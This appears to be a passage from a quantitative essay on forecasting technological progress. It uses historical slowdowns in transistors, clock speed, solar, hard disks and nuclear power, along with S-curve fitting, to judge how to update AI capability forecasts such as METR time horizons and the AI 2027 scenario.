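| 5 | 93% | 5.4 years |
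| 16 | 98% | 5.1 years |

With only one year on record, forecasting from today's level with the average drift is the same as a time stretch. The stretch is then the best available estimate, but a very uncertain one.

AI is closer to the top of this table than to the bottom. Its capabilities have grown at roughly their present speed only since 2024, which gives two or three yearly changes. The error formula requires at least four, because with fewer the volatility is so uncertain that the expected squared error has no finite value.

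Frequent AI model releases don't make up for the short record. In a random walk with drift, the estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them, so the values in between don't affect it. Thirty models tested over two and a half years give a better estimate of the volatility than three models over the same period, but no better estimate of the drift.

A scenario such as *AI 2027* raises another difficulty. Its forecast speed doesn't come from a record at all, since its writers expected AI to go faster than it ever had. The forecaster has to decide how many years of evidence their judgement is worth. If she counts it as n years at full speed, and AI has since run at a fraction k of that speed for t years, the averaged speed is

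(n + kt) ÷ (n + t).

The August 2026 grading gives a k of about 0.75 after 16 months. In the original scenario, the takeoff fills 2027. If the scenario counts as four years of evidence, the new speed is 94% of the scenario's, and the takeoff runs from about May 2027 to June 2028. If it counts as one year, the speed is 86% and the takeoff runs from June 2027 to August 2028. If it counts as no evidence, the speed is 75%, as in a plain stretch, and the takeoff runs from August 2027 to December 2028.

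The start moves by only about three months between these cases, but the end moves by six. A large n makes sense for anyone who trusts the forecasters' reasoning about why AI should speed up, and an n near zero makes sense for a sceptic. The older technologies can't settle the choice of n, because their forecasts extended a measured trend and didn't predict an acceleration.

### Why one slow year often follows another

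So far the example assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In the data, slow years tend to follow slow years, and fast years tend to follow fast ones. This pattern, called autocorrelation, is the strongest argument in these tests for expecting some further slowing.

Farmer and Lafond added it to their model by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θ × v_(t−1).

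Here v_t is the new shock in year t, and θ is the share of last year's shock that returns this year. After leaving out eight doubtful cases, they found a positive θ for 35 of the remaining 45 technologies. The average was between 0.25 and 0.27, depending on the weighting. Matching the size of the actual forecast errors required a larger value, 0.63.

In the example of one slow year in five, speed in the slow year was 0.28 below the revised drift of 0.93. Expected speed in the sixth year is therefore 0.86 if θ is 0.25 and 0.75 if θ is 0.63, and it returns to 0.93 after that. The carry-over adds about one month to the fixed delay in the first case and two in the second.

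Some of the carry-over may come from averaging. Many of the figures are calendar-year averages, and averaging creates autocorrelation even when the underlying shocks are independent. For a pure random walk, yearly averaging alone produces a θ of about 0.27, almost exactly the average Farmer and Lafond found. The higher value of 0.63 could reflect true persistence or other errors in the simple model. For Wright's law, Lafond and colleagues estimated the same kind of carry-over at 0.19.

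When Farmer and Lafond included the carry-over in their forecasts, the errors fell by only a few percent, even one year ahead. Their data series are too short to show whether a slow spell ends after one extra year, as they assume, or fades out over several.

A second, weaker sign of slowing is that the technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast over long periods. The difference was statistically significant only for forecasts more than 11 years ahead, and far fewer technologies have records long enough to test those.

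### Tests since 2020

Later work hasn't confirmed this slight slowing. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 forecasting studies, describes a 2021 test by Meng and colleagues on six energy technologies. Every method in the test forecast slower cost falls than those that occurred. The test also compared forecasts based on past data with expert judgement. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, forecasts from experience curves, another name for Wright's law, beat the experts.

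Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, ran new hindcasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They used Lafond and colleagues' version of Wright's law, which includes accumulating shocks. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but their ranges were wide enough to reflect the greater uncertainty.

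Experts in this field have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, the opposite of *AI 2027*'s mistake. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Extending the measured trend would have given a much better forecast.

The result for electrolysers is the most relevant to AI, because AI's record is also short. *The structure of technological learning* shows that researchers who assume the same learning rate for a technology with a short record can still get quite different cost projections, depending on whether they think experience with one design or in one region also lowers costs elsewhere. AI forecasters face a similar choice when they decide whether to extend the trend of one company or of the whole industry.

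### How far the results apply to AI

The tests measure costs, while most AI forecasts concern capabilities. This difference may not matter much, since *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats measures of performance as growing exponentially over the long run, just as costs fall. Farmer and Lafond used costs because they are easy to compare, though even costs are imperfect, since a television from one decade isn't the same product as one from another. The units of AI capability are more doubtful. A random walk with a constant drift makes sense only on a scale where steady progress is a straight line, which for the time horizon means counting doublings.

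Speed is a bigger difference between AI and these technologies. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of those series end in the early 1970s. Only five (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) had a drift larger than 0.3 a year. The fastest, DNA sequencing, had a drift of 0.84 and a volatility almost as large. A time horizon that doubles every four months has a drift of about 2.1, two and a half times that of DNA sequencing. If volatility keeps rising with speed, as it does in the database, AI progress should vary a lot from year to year, and one bad grading would be even weaker evidence, but this extrapolates the pattern well beyond the data.

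Farmer and Lafond's choice of 53 technologies probably makes forecasting look easier than it is. They dropped 13 series that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including corn, crude oil and nuclear power. A forecaster partway through a series that later stalled would not have known this, and would have wrongly forecast continued progress. The tests leave out some of those cases. Way and colleagues note that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, though AI clearly belongs among the improving ones so far. The tests therefore give a fair idea of how much an improving technology fluctuates, but they understate the chance that it stops improving.

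The tests also don't rule out regime changes. Farmer and Lafond found clear examples of trends that broke, but they didn't model the breaks. They concluded only that breaks are not large or common enough to ruin forecasts across many technologies. For a single technology, one break can matter more than anything else.

AI's time horizon has had such a break, so we can run a small forecasting test on past data. The horizon doubled every 5.4 months on average from March 2023 to November 2025, but every 3.9 months from October 2024 to November 2025. If we extrapolate from the November 2025 horizon of almost five hours, the longer record gives a forecast of about 23 hours for November 2026, and the shorter record gives about 42. The latest models have reached roughly 40 hours.

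So the forecast from the shorter record was more accurate, contrary to the general rule. This is only one forecast, and METR measured the newest models on longer tasks than the earlier ones. But a forecaster who had good reason to believe that the growth rate changed in 2024 was right to discard the older data. She could point to the known change in how companies trained their models and to the size of the jump in several measures at once. A scenario's 65% grade after nine months is much weaker evidence of a change in the growth rate, because it doesn't show that AI slowed down at all.

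The last difference is that none of these technologies did its own research. Computers come closest, since engineers use them to design better computers. Nagy and colleagues, like Farmer and Lafond, cite studies in which information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Farmer and Lafond infer that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less. If AI speeds up AI research, the drift will rise as AI improves, so an average of past drifts will be too low.

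Restarting from today's level still works in that case, but the forecaster has to choose the doubling time by AI's current level rather than by the calendar date. Suppose a forecast has AI's time horizon doubling every four months when the horizon is one week and every two months when it is six months, because better AI does more of the research. If AI reaches the one-week horizon half a year late, she should still use the four-month doubling time. Using the faster doubling forecast for that date would assume research help from AI systems that don't exist yet.

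## Five technologies whose progress slowed

The tests by Farmer and Lafond measure the average error of a simple forecasting rule, but they don't explain why any single technology slowed down. The histories of transistor counts, processor clock speed, solar modules, hard disks and nuclear power give some of the reasons. People remember these five because their trends broke, so the cases show what can happen after a slowdown but not how often it happens.

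### Transistor counts

In 1965 Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on the most complex chips would keep doubling every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. The number did reach 65,000 by then, and according to Computer History Museum's *2015*, Moore checked the forecast himself in 1975. A grader would have given the forecast a pace multiplier of 1.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore nevertheless expected the pace to halve. He had split the growth since 1959 into its sources and judged each one separately.

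| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Gain | Doublings | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | no change in the trend |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32-fold | 5.0 | no slowdown in the near future |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100-fold | 6.6 | at most another factor of four |

Together these sources produced 16 doublings in 16 years. The third was the largest, but designers had nearly used it up. Early chips devoted much of their surface to insulating and connecting components, and by 1975 the densest memory chips had little of that space left to save. Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that the pace would slow to roughly one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

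That pace lasted for about 40 years, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019). A rough calculation supports this. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues), a database of 790 processors, lists 2,300 transistors for Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971. Twenty doublings over 40 years would raise that to 2.4 billion, and processors did contain billions of transistors by then. Doubling every year would have produced about a million times as many.

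Moore's reason for the slowdown also holds up. In the 25 years after Intel released its 80386 processor, transistor counts rose 16,000-fold. Smaller features explain a factor of almost 4,000 and larger chips a factor of nearly three, which leaves less than a factor of two for cleverer layouts. (Moore's example from 1975 was a memory chip and these are processors, so the comparison is loose.)

This is the closest of the five to a true time stretch. The growth was a plain exponential, so halving its rate makes the rest of the path take twice as long. Moore predicted the halving before any shortfall had appeared. Anyone who waited to measure a shortfall would have underestimated the slowdown. If the change came in 1980, someone measuring the average pace since 1965 would have found a multiplier of 0.8 in 1990, even though the pace had been 0.5 for ten years. Like Moore, the AI Futures Project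 looked beyond the measured pace in February 2026, when it measured 65% but forecast a slower pace because it expected inputs to grow more slowly.

Progress in DRAM, the main memory in computers, slowed twice, according to a textbook account cited in Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. Capacity per chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

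Even for processors, the pace may have been steady only on average. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, fitted waves to the number of transistors per unit of area between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then barely grew for at least three years. If the waves are real, a forecaster who measured progress during a pause would have found a pace near zero but should not have changed their forecast.

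### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of elementary steps it takes per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Rising clock speed was a major reason computers got faster. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that performance on standard tests grew more than 50% a year until about 2004, and then much more slowly.

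The cause was heat. For a given design, the heat a chip produces per unit of area follows

heat per area ∝ clock speed × voltage² ÷ feature size,

where the feature size is the width of the chip's smallest structures. Suppose a new generation of chips has features 0.7 times as wide. If engineers also cut the voltage to 0.7 times its old value, they can run the clock 1.4 times as fast and the heat per area stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. If the voltage stays where it is, the same step doubles the heat.

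Voltage did stop falling, and The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives two reasons: engineers had difficulty going below one volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked too much current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Heat per area had already been rising for years. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, voltage fell fourfold while features shrank 16-fold and clock speed rose 200-fold, so by the formula heat per area should have risen 200-fold. Danowitz and colleagues found that it had risen only about 32-fold by 2005, because designers had learned to save power, for instance by switching off idle parts of the chip, but those savings had stopped growing.

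Few forecasts from the period allowed for the possibility that clock speeds would stop rising. In AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, Intel promised 10 GHz processors when its fastest ran at 1.5 GHz. In *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*, AnandTech considered 8 to 10 GHz realistic within five years.

The semiconductor industry's joint roadmap was more careful and already included slower growth in clock speed. Kahng (2002) explains in *ITRS-2001 Overview* that clock speed had been doubling every two years. Half of that gain came from smaller transistors and the other half from splitting each instruction into shorter stages, which designers couldn't do much further. In the 2001 edition, forecasters therefore projected that clock speed would double about every three years until 2010 and about every five years after that, reaching 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

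By 2007 the roadmap's model started from 4.7 GHz, which the 2001 edition had forecast for the second half of 2004. In six years, the industry had made about 3.6 years of the forecast progress, a pace multiplier of 0.6, close to the first grade for *AI 2027*. Stretching the rest of the forecast to match that pace would have moved 28.8 GHz from 2016 to about 2026.

Clock speeds had in fact stopped rising, but the roadmap's forecasters responded by repeatedly lowering their predicted growth rate. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a write-up of an unfinished research project, gives the predicted rates as 17% a year in the 2005 edition, 8% in 2007 and apparently about 4% in 2011, although the roadmap had also changed its metric by then. Each revision roughly halved the rate but still assumed that the old path continued, when the forecasters should have concluded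 that clock speeds had saturated.

The error spread to people who relied on the roadmap. Rieber notes that Ray Kurzweil used it in *The Singularity Is Near* to extend a chart of clock speed to 2016, and that actual speeds fell well short. But the book's broader claim held up better, since computations per dollar kept growing exponentially for at least several years after clock speed stalled.

Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 test results from 2017 to 2024. Performance still rises, but the fitted line is straight, so the percentage gain shrinks each year. Graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once, did better. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected data on more than 4,000 processors and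 graphics chips and found that graphics chips' performance was still climbing, partly because their clock speeds were still rising.

So one measure leveled off while the technology kept improving. The slowdown hardly affected programs that could divide their work among many cores, but it was a lasting bottleneck for programs that ran one step after another. Anyone forecasting computer speed in 2004 would therefore have needed to specify the task.

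### Solar modules

The price of solar modules, or panels, had been falling for decades when it began to rise after 2003, an interruption documented by Wiser (2008) in *Global Photovoltaic Market Trend Analysis*. Farmer and Lafond put the drop at 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, and at about 10% a year since 1980.

Most solar cells, the parts of a module that generate electricity, are made mainly of purified silicon, whose biggest buyers had always been chipmakers. In 2004 Germany greatly increased its subsidies for solar power, and demand jumped. According to The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008), the price of silicon rose from $25 a kilogram in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008.

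One rule that did well across many technologies takes the average price change over the last five years and extends it from the current price. Solar module prices had risen over the five years before 2008, so at the start of that year the rule would have forecast more than $4 a watt in 2013. The actual price at the end of 2013 was under $0.80, according to *Are Recent Declines in Solar PV Module Prices Sustainable*, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of five.

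A fixed delay does only slightly better. If prices had resumed falling 10% a year from their 2008 level of about $4, they would have reached roughly $2.10 six years later, but they fell about 24% a year instead.

That was enough to take them back to the old trend line, and not just to its slope. In the United States, modules cost a little over $3 a watt in 2003. Ten years of uninterrupted 10% falls would have brought them to about $1.10, so by the end of 2013 they were cheaper than if the shortage had never happened. (The 10% average includes the steep fall after 2008. The earlier trend was slower, which makes the recovery look even stronger.)

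Solar module prices also returned to their trend when measured against cumulative production. Richard Swanson, who founded the solar company SunPower, had shown that prices fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. Prices were above that line in 2008 and 2009, but TaiyangNews' *Price Trends Since The Early Solar Years* reports that they later followed it down to less than 30 cents a watt. Subsidies had also made production grow faster, so prices on the production-based line fell faster over time than prices on a calendar-based line.

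The shortage raised module prices more than it raised the cost of making modules, which helps explain why the recovery was so complete. Wiser described profit margins growing at every stage of the industry, and manufacturers planning large expansions as a result. When the new supply arrived, prices could fall both because margins could shrink and because manufacturing had improved for several years.

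This is the opposite of what Farmer and Lafond found for technologies in general, where a lag usually lasts. It also makes Nagy and colleagues' forecast of a sudden drop in solar prices look better than it did at first, because the drop did come, a few years later than they predicted.

### Hard disks

Engineers measure progress in hard disks by areal density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. Over the long run it kept pace with transistors. The Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in* gives 2,000 bits in 1957 and a trillion in 2015, an average growth of 41% a year, but the rate varied widely from one long stretch to another.

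| Period | Growth per year | Years needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 years as the early technology matured | 25% | 10 |
| After new read heads arrived | 60% | 5 |
| Average, 1957–2015 | 41% | 7 |
| Forecast for 2011–2016 | 19% | 13 |
| Eight years to the mid-2010s | 14% | 18 |

A forecaster partway through the 25% period could have stretched the original path and been right for years. Then magnetoresistive heads, which sense much weaker magnetic signals, more than doubled the growth rate, and progress would have been much faster than she forecast.

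The second slowdown, in storage, coincided with floods in Thailand that destroyed several hard-disk factories in October 2011. The cost per gigabyte had been falling exponentially for about 30 years, but it rose and then stayed roughly flat. Rieber blamed the floods, "at least for now", and contrasted this slowdown with that of clock speed, which had stopped rising because of physical limits. Anyone who accepted that explanation would have expected a fixed delay, or even a full recovery like the one in solar power.

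But the number of bits engineers could fit on a square inch was also growing more slowly, and the floods can't explain that. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, an IBM analysis by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, put density growth at 14% a year over eight years and found that it was still slowing at the end of that period. Because the floods offered a good explanation for the slowdown, people had little reason to look for a lasting change in the trend.

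*Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density* (Eddy, 2012) reported a forecast of 19% growth a year, made by the analysis firm IHS seven months after the floods. Measured in doublings, that is half the long-run pace, but it was still too optimistic. The eight-year average of 14% is three-quarters of the forecast pace, and growth in those five years was probably lower, because the average includes earlier, faster growth.

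As of 2017, disk density growth had not recovered. The first slump shows that such a period can end, but recovery took about 20 years and required a new component. Meanwhile, the storage industry could also use flash memory, the kind found in phones. Fontana and colleagues found that its density was growing by 33% a year with no sign of slowing. As with clock speed, the right forecast depended on whether the forecaster was interested in disks or in storage generally.

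### Nuclear power

Nuclear power's early progress reversed instead of continuing more slowly along its forecast path. Lang (2017) studied seven countries that built 58% of the world's reactors, and found that construction costs fell quickly at first, then rose quickly from the late 1960s and the 1970s. Lang calculates that nuclear power could now cost around a tenth as much if the early trend had continued to 2015. That figure extends a short early record by about 45 years, so it is better evidence of how steep the first decline was than of what anyone could have achieved.

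American utilities kept forecasting low costs. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compared the first estimates for 75 reactors with their final costs. The figures below are averages in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest.

| Construction began | Reactors | Utilities' estimate | Actual cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 | 194% |
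| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 | 169% |

The utilities did learn, but about eight years late. Their estimate for reactors begun in 1974 and 1975 almost equals what reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 actually cost. A reactor takes so long to build that its true cost is known only after the owners of many others have committed to building them, whereas solar manufacturers find out what a module costs within months.

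No time stretch can describe a cost that rises above its starting point, because the forecast path never goes that high. A constant correction would have helped if applied to the price instead of the date. Farmer and Lafond cite an estimate that American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, so tripling every forecast would have made it more accurate than most of the experts' forecasts.

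The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made things worse. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* shows costs of nearly $11,000 per kilowatt (in 2010 dollars) and building times of 13 to 17 years for American reactors under construction at the time. But the accident can't explain why the trend reversed, because that happened years earlier, and reactors begun in 1966 already cost twice their estimates.

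France suggests another cause. It had a single state utility, stable regulation and one standard reactor design, licensed from the American company Westinghouse. But Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, estimated that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after inflation. Average construction time doubled from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last. Grubler attributes most of this to design changes: bigger reactors, French replacements for American components, and then an entirely new French model. Each change was meant to save money or help French industry, but each made some of the builders' earlier experience less useful.

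French forecasters did well when they followed the latest costs. In 1976 the state utility, EDF, forecast a cost of less than 6,500 francs per kilowatt for 1985. In 1978 it raised the forecast to 7,800, and Grubler's estimate of the actual cost is 7,833. The forecasts went wrong when they assumed savings from the larger reactors and the new model, neither of which had a track record.

Other researchers dispute how general this pattern is. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used official figures that the French state auditor had published since Grubler's study. They found a smaller increase than Grubler had, and that costs fell when builders repeated the same size and type of reactor. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that the American and French studies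 covered only 26% of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, answered that Lovering and colleagues had selected their data and left out interest, which is far higher for a reactor that takes twice as long to build. The dispute is about how much costs rose and where, but nobody's figures support the original forecasts for the United States.

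### What forecasters could have known in advance

These cases could not have been told apart by the size of the shortfall, and knowing the cause was much more useful. Transistor counts were exactly on schedule in 1975, shortly before their pace halved. In 2007 clock speed had a multiplier of 0.6, while solar modules had gone backwards for four years. Solar later recovered completely, but clock speed never did.

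Sometimes progress slowed because of a known physical limit. A University of Washington teaching slide, *So far, the scaling trends are exponential*, draws on a 1997 paper and says that growth in chip complexity might last until transistors could shrink no further, but that growth in clock speed would end sooner. Both predictions were right. Dennard's 1974 paper had already noted that one kind of leakage wouldn't shrink along with the transistor.

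Such warnings are better at predicting what will stop than when it will stop. The roadmap's forecasters used the name "Red Brick Wall" for requirements that nobody knew how to meet. In 1999 they warned that it could block further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 they moved the date up to 2003. Manufacturers got past it, in part with a new insulating material in 2007. The roadmap did not list heat, the limit that did stop clock speeds from rising, among its reasons for slower clocks until 2007. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* reports that Dennard, when asked whether the early forecasts had been wishful thinking, replied that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." Forecasters who study limits on the chips and electricity available to AI face the same difficulty with dates.

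A scarce input with a price was the easiest sign to read. When silicon reached ten times its old price, forecasters could see what was wrong and producers could profit by making more. In August 2008, with silicon near its peak price, The Economist expected the shortage to ease soon, and in December Wiser could point to expansions already under way. PV Tech's *Photovoltaic industry 2009* recalls an earlier panic over silicon in 1995, when the price of scrap nearly doubled and manufacturers announced price increases, but average module prices fell 5% that year. The hard-disk case shows that this sign can mislead. The floods were as visible as the silicon shortage and did raise prices, but they had no bearing on storage density, which made disks cheaper in the long run.

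The third sign was that the product changed. A forecast that costs will fall with experience assumes that people keep making roughly the same thing. Solar manufacturers did so millions of times, but French builders began with 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts, moved to 20 of 1,300 and ended with four of 1,500. The industry knew the plans for each step before it knew the costs.

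## S-curves and the estimation of ceilings

The chip industry's forecasters kept lowering their predicted growth rate for clock speed after clock speed had already stopped rising. A way to estimate the ceiling in advance would have helped them greatly. Many forecasters have tried to estimate ceilings by fitting S-curves to early data, but they mostly fail because data on a growing quantity contain very little information about its ceiling until the quantity is about halfway there.

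### The logistic curve

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

y(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

L is the ceiling. The midpoint, t₀, is the date when y reaches half the ceiling, which is also when it gains the most per month. The speed, k, is the growth rate at the start, when the curve is almost exponential. At any later level, the growth rate is k × (1 − y/L). A quantity at 10% of its ceiling has therefore lost only a tenth of its original growth rate, and a forecaster has only that small loss from which to estimate the ceiling.

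Suppose two time horizons are both one hour today and double every four months at first. One has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

| Month | Horizon with a ceiling of 100 hours | Horizon with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 24 | 39 | 60 |
| 32 | 72 | 204 |
| 48 | 98 | 804 |

The lower curve passes its midpoint in month 27. In month 16, the two curves differ by 13%, far less than the error in any real measurement. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about eleven times the bottom, while the two curves don't differ by a factor of two until month 28.

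Ceilings are easier to estimate for logistic curves than for some other S-curves, because a logistic's slight early bend depends on its ceiling. Three perfect measurements would therefore determine all three parameters. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) constructed S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and only then slow down. Two such curves with ceilings ten times apart can be identical until the lower one is halfway up, so even perfect data from before that point could not distinguish them.

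Nobody knows in advance which kind of S-curve a technology will follow, if it follows one at all. The logistic curve grows fastest at 50% of its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, a common alternative, grows fastest at 37%. If a time horizon's monthly gains peak when the horizon is 10 hours, the ceiling is 20 hours under the logistic and 27 under the Gompertz.

### What goes wrong in early fits

People often fit S-curves to unfinished growth, and Sandberg and colleagues found that these fits tend to go wrong in the same way. They put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling near twice the current level. On a logistic curve these are the same error, since the midpoint is at half the ceiling. The forecaster therefore predicts that growth is about to slow.

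Oil is the best-known example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have predicted an imminent world peak ever since, while production kept rising. They had plenty of data and good reason to expect a ceiling, because oil is finite. In a faster example, a July 2020 paper predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

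Sandberg and colleagues also tested the problem on artificial data. They took five noisy measurements from the first half of a logistic curve whose ceiling was 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the researchers supplied the true speed. They allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, so a real forecaster would probably do worse.

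Theodore Modis describes the same bias in the parts he wrote on logistic growth for *Forecasting*, a review by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020). Whatever software a forecaster uses, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. Modis and Alain Debecker ran 35,000 fits on simulated data to measure how uncertain the curve's three parameters are. They published tables that give the uncertainty for a given level of noise and share of the S-curve that the data cover. But a forecaster who knew that share would already know the ceiling.

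Modis advises fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and preferring the fit with the highest ceiling, which is usually the one that gives recent points the most weight. Sandberg and colleagues repeat this advice and suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound. Even this rule requires some knowledge of the process, because the estimate is more likely to be too high if whatever limits growth acts early and strongly.

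S-curves fitted early can also predict growth that never happens. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) tested S-curves on 148 research fields, using the number of papers posted online each month. It forecast three years ahead from the first third of each record, and again from the first two-thirds, and compared these forecasts with those from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from recent values and recent errors.

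The two methods had similar median errors, 36% for S-curves and 38% for ARIMA, but their average errors were 985% and 50%. The S-curve average was so high because a few fits to young fields predicted huge growth that never came. An S-curve has to take off somewhere, and when the data were flat, the software could put the take-off just after the last data point without worsening the fit. S-curves became useful once most of the growth had already happened. In the smaller group of fields that the researchers held back for a final test, S-curves fitted to two-thirds of the record had an average error of 35%, compared with 50% for ARIMA.

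### Whether technologies follow S-curves at all

S-curves are nevertheless the most popular shape in the field. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and counted 72 uses of a forecasting method, of which 16 were S-curves and 9 were exponentials.

The review covers eight comparisons in which researchers tested S-curves against a different family of methods and named a winner. An S-curve won only one, for a welding technology. S-curves lost on skyscrapers, passenger aircraft, organic light-emitting diodes and patents for lasers, among others. The researchers had invented several of the winning methods themselves, so the results probably make S-curves look somewhat worse than they are.

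Sood and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in 2012, on 25 technologies, including car batteries, printers, monitors and computer memory. They held back the last five years of data and compared how well it was predicted by the logistic, Gompertz and other S-curves, Moore's law, and their own "step and wait" model. Their model assumes that a technology stays at the same level for a while and then jumps, and it predicts the size of the jump and the length of the wait separately. Step and wait had the lowest error.

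Waits between jumps in progress would mislead anyone grading a forecast, as would the pauses that Burg and Ausubel found in transistor density. A flat stretch looks like the top of an S-curve, and anyone who measures the pace just after a jump will get a figure well above 1.

The review left out studies of how products spread, where S-curves are better justified. A product can't have more users than there are people, so a forecaster knows roughly where the ceiling is. Performance usually has no such countable limit.

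### How S-curves add up to steady growth

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticizes the common slogan that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. The slogan is technically true but little help in predicting when growth will level off. For example, the airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of technology, and the ceiling of one generation was not the ceiling for speed. Hard disks followed a similar pattern when new read heads arrived.

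Suppose each new AI technique multiplies the time horizon by eight over a year and then adds nothing more, and that the next technique starts just as the last one runs out. Multiplying by eight is three doublings, so the horizon doubles every four months for as long as new techniques keep coming. The horizon therefore grows exponentially even though the gains from each technique follow an S-curve.

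Progress after a shortfall then depends on when the techniques arrive. If one comes six months late and the rest follow at the usual intervals, progress is delayed by a fixed six months. If they start coming every 18 months instead of every 12, the horizon doubles every six months on average, which is the same as a stretch at two-thirds of the old pace. If no more come, progress saturates, but during the first gap this looks the same as the other two cases.

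A series of S-curves can itself level off. Modis notes that a large S-curve often consists of successive smaller ones. In most of the United States, daily Covid-19 infections rose in two S-shaped steps between March and July 2020, each ending in a plateau. Someone who fitted a single curve during the first plateau would have mistaken it for the final ceiling.

### The dispute over METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the main attempt to find a ceiling in AI progress. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so growth had already passed its fastest point. METR's original paper also tried a logistic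 curve, but its midpoint was far in the future.

Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR minimised the squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. Using minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. Suppose a curve is 50% too low for GPT-4, which had a horizon of about five minutes, and 50% too low for GPT-5, at 137 minutes. The second error adds about 750 times as much to the total as the first, whereas in logarithms the two count equally. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero would have added only about 25 to the logistic's total squared error of roughly 410. The fit therefore mainly describes the models released from late 2024 to November 2025.

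Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their errors in minutes. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the average squared error they report.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | error in minutes | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves multiplied together | match to results on individual tasks | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | error in logarithms | 18 minutes |
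| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied together | match to results on individual tasks | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials multiplied together | match to results on individual tasks | 54 minutes |

The logistic curve scores best on the measure it was fitted to minimise, and it has one more adjustable parameter than METR's exponential. The researchers acknowledge both problems, call the comparison unfair, and note that they scored every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

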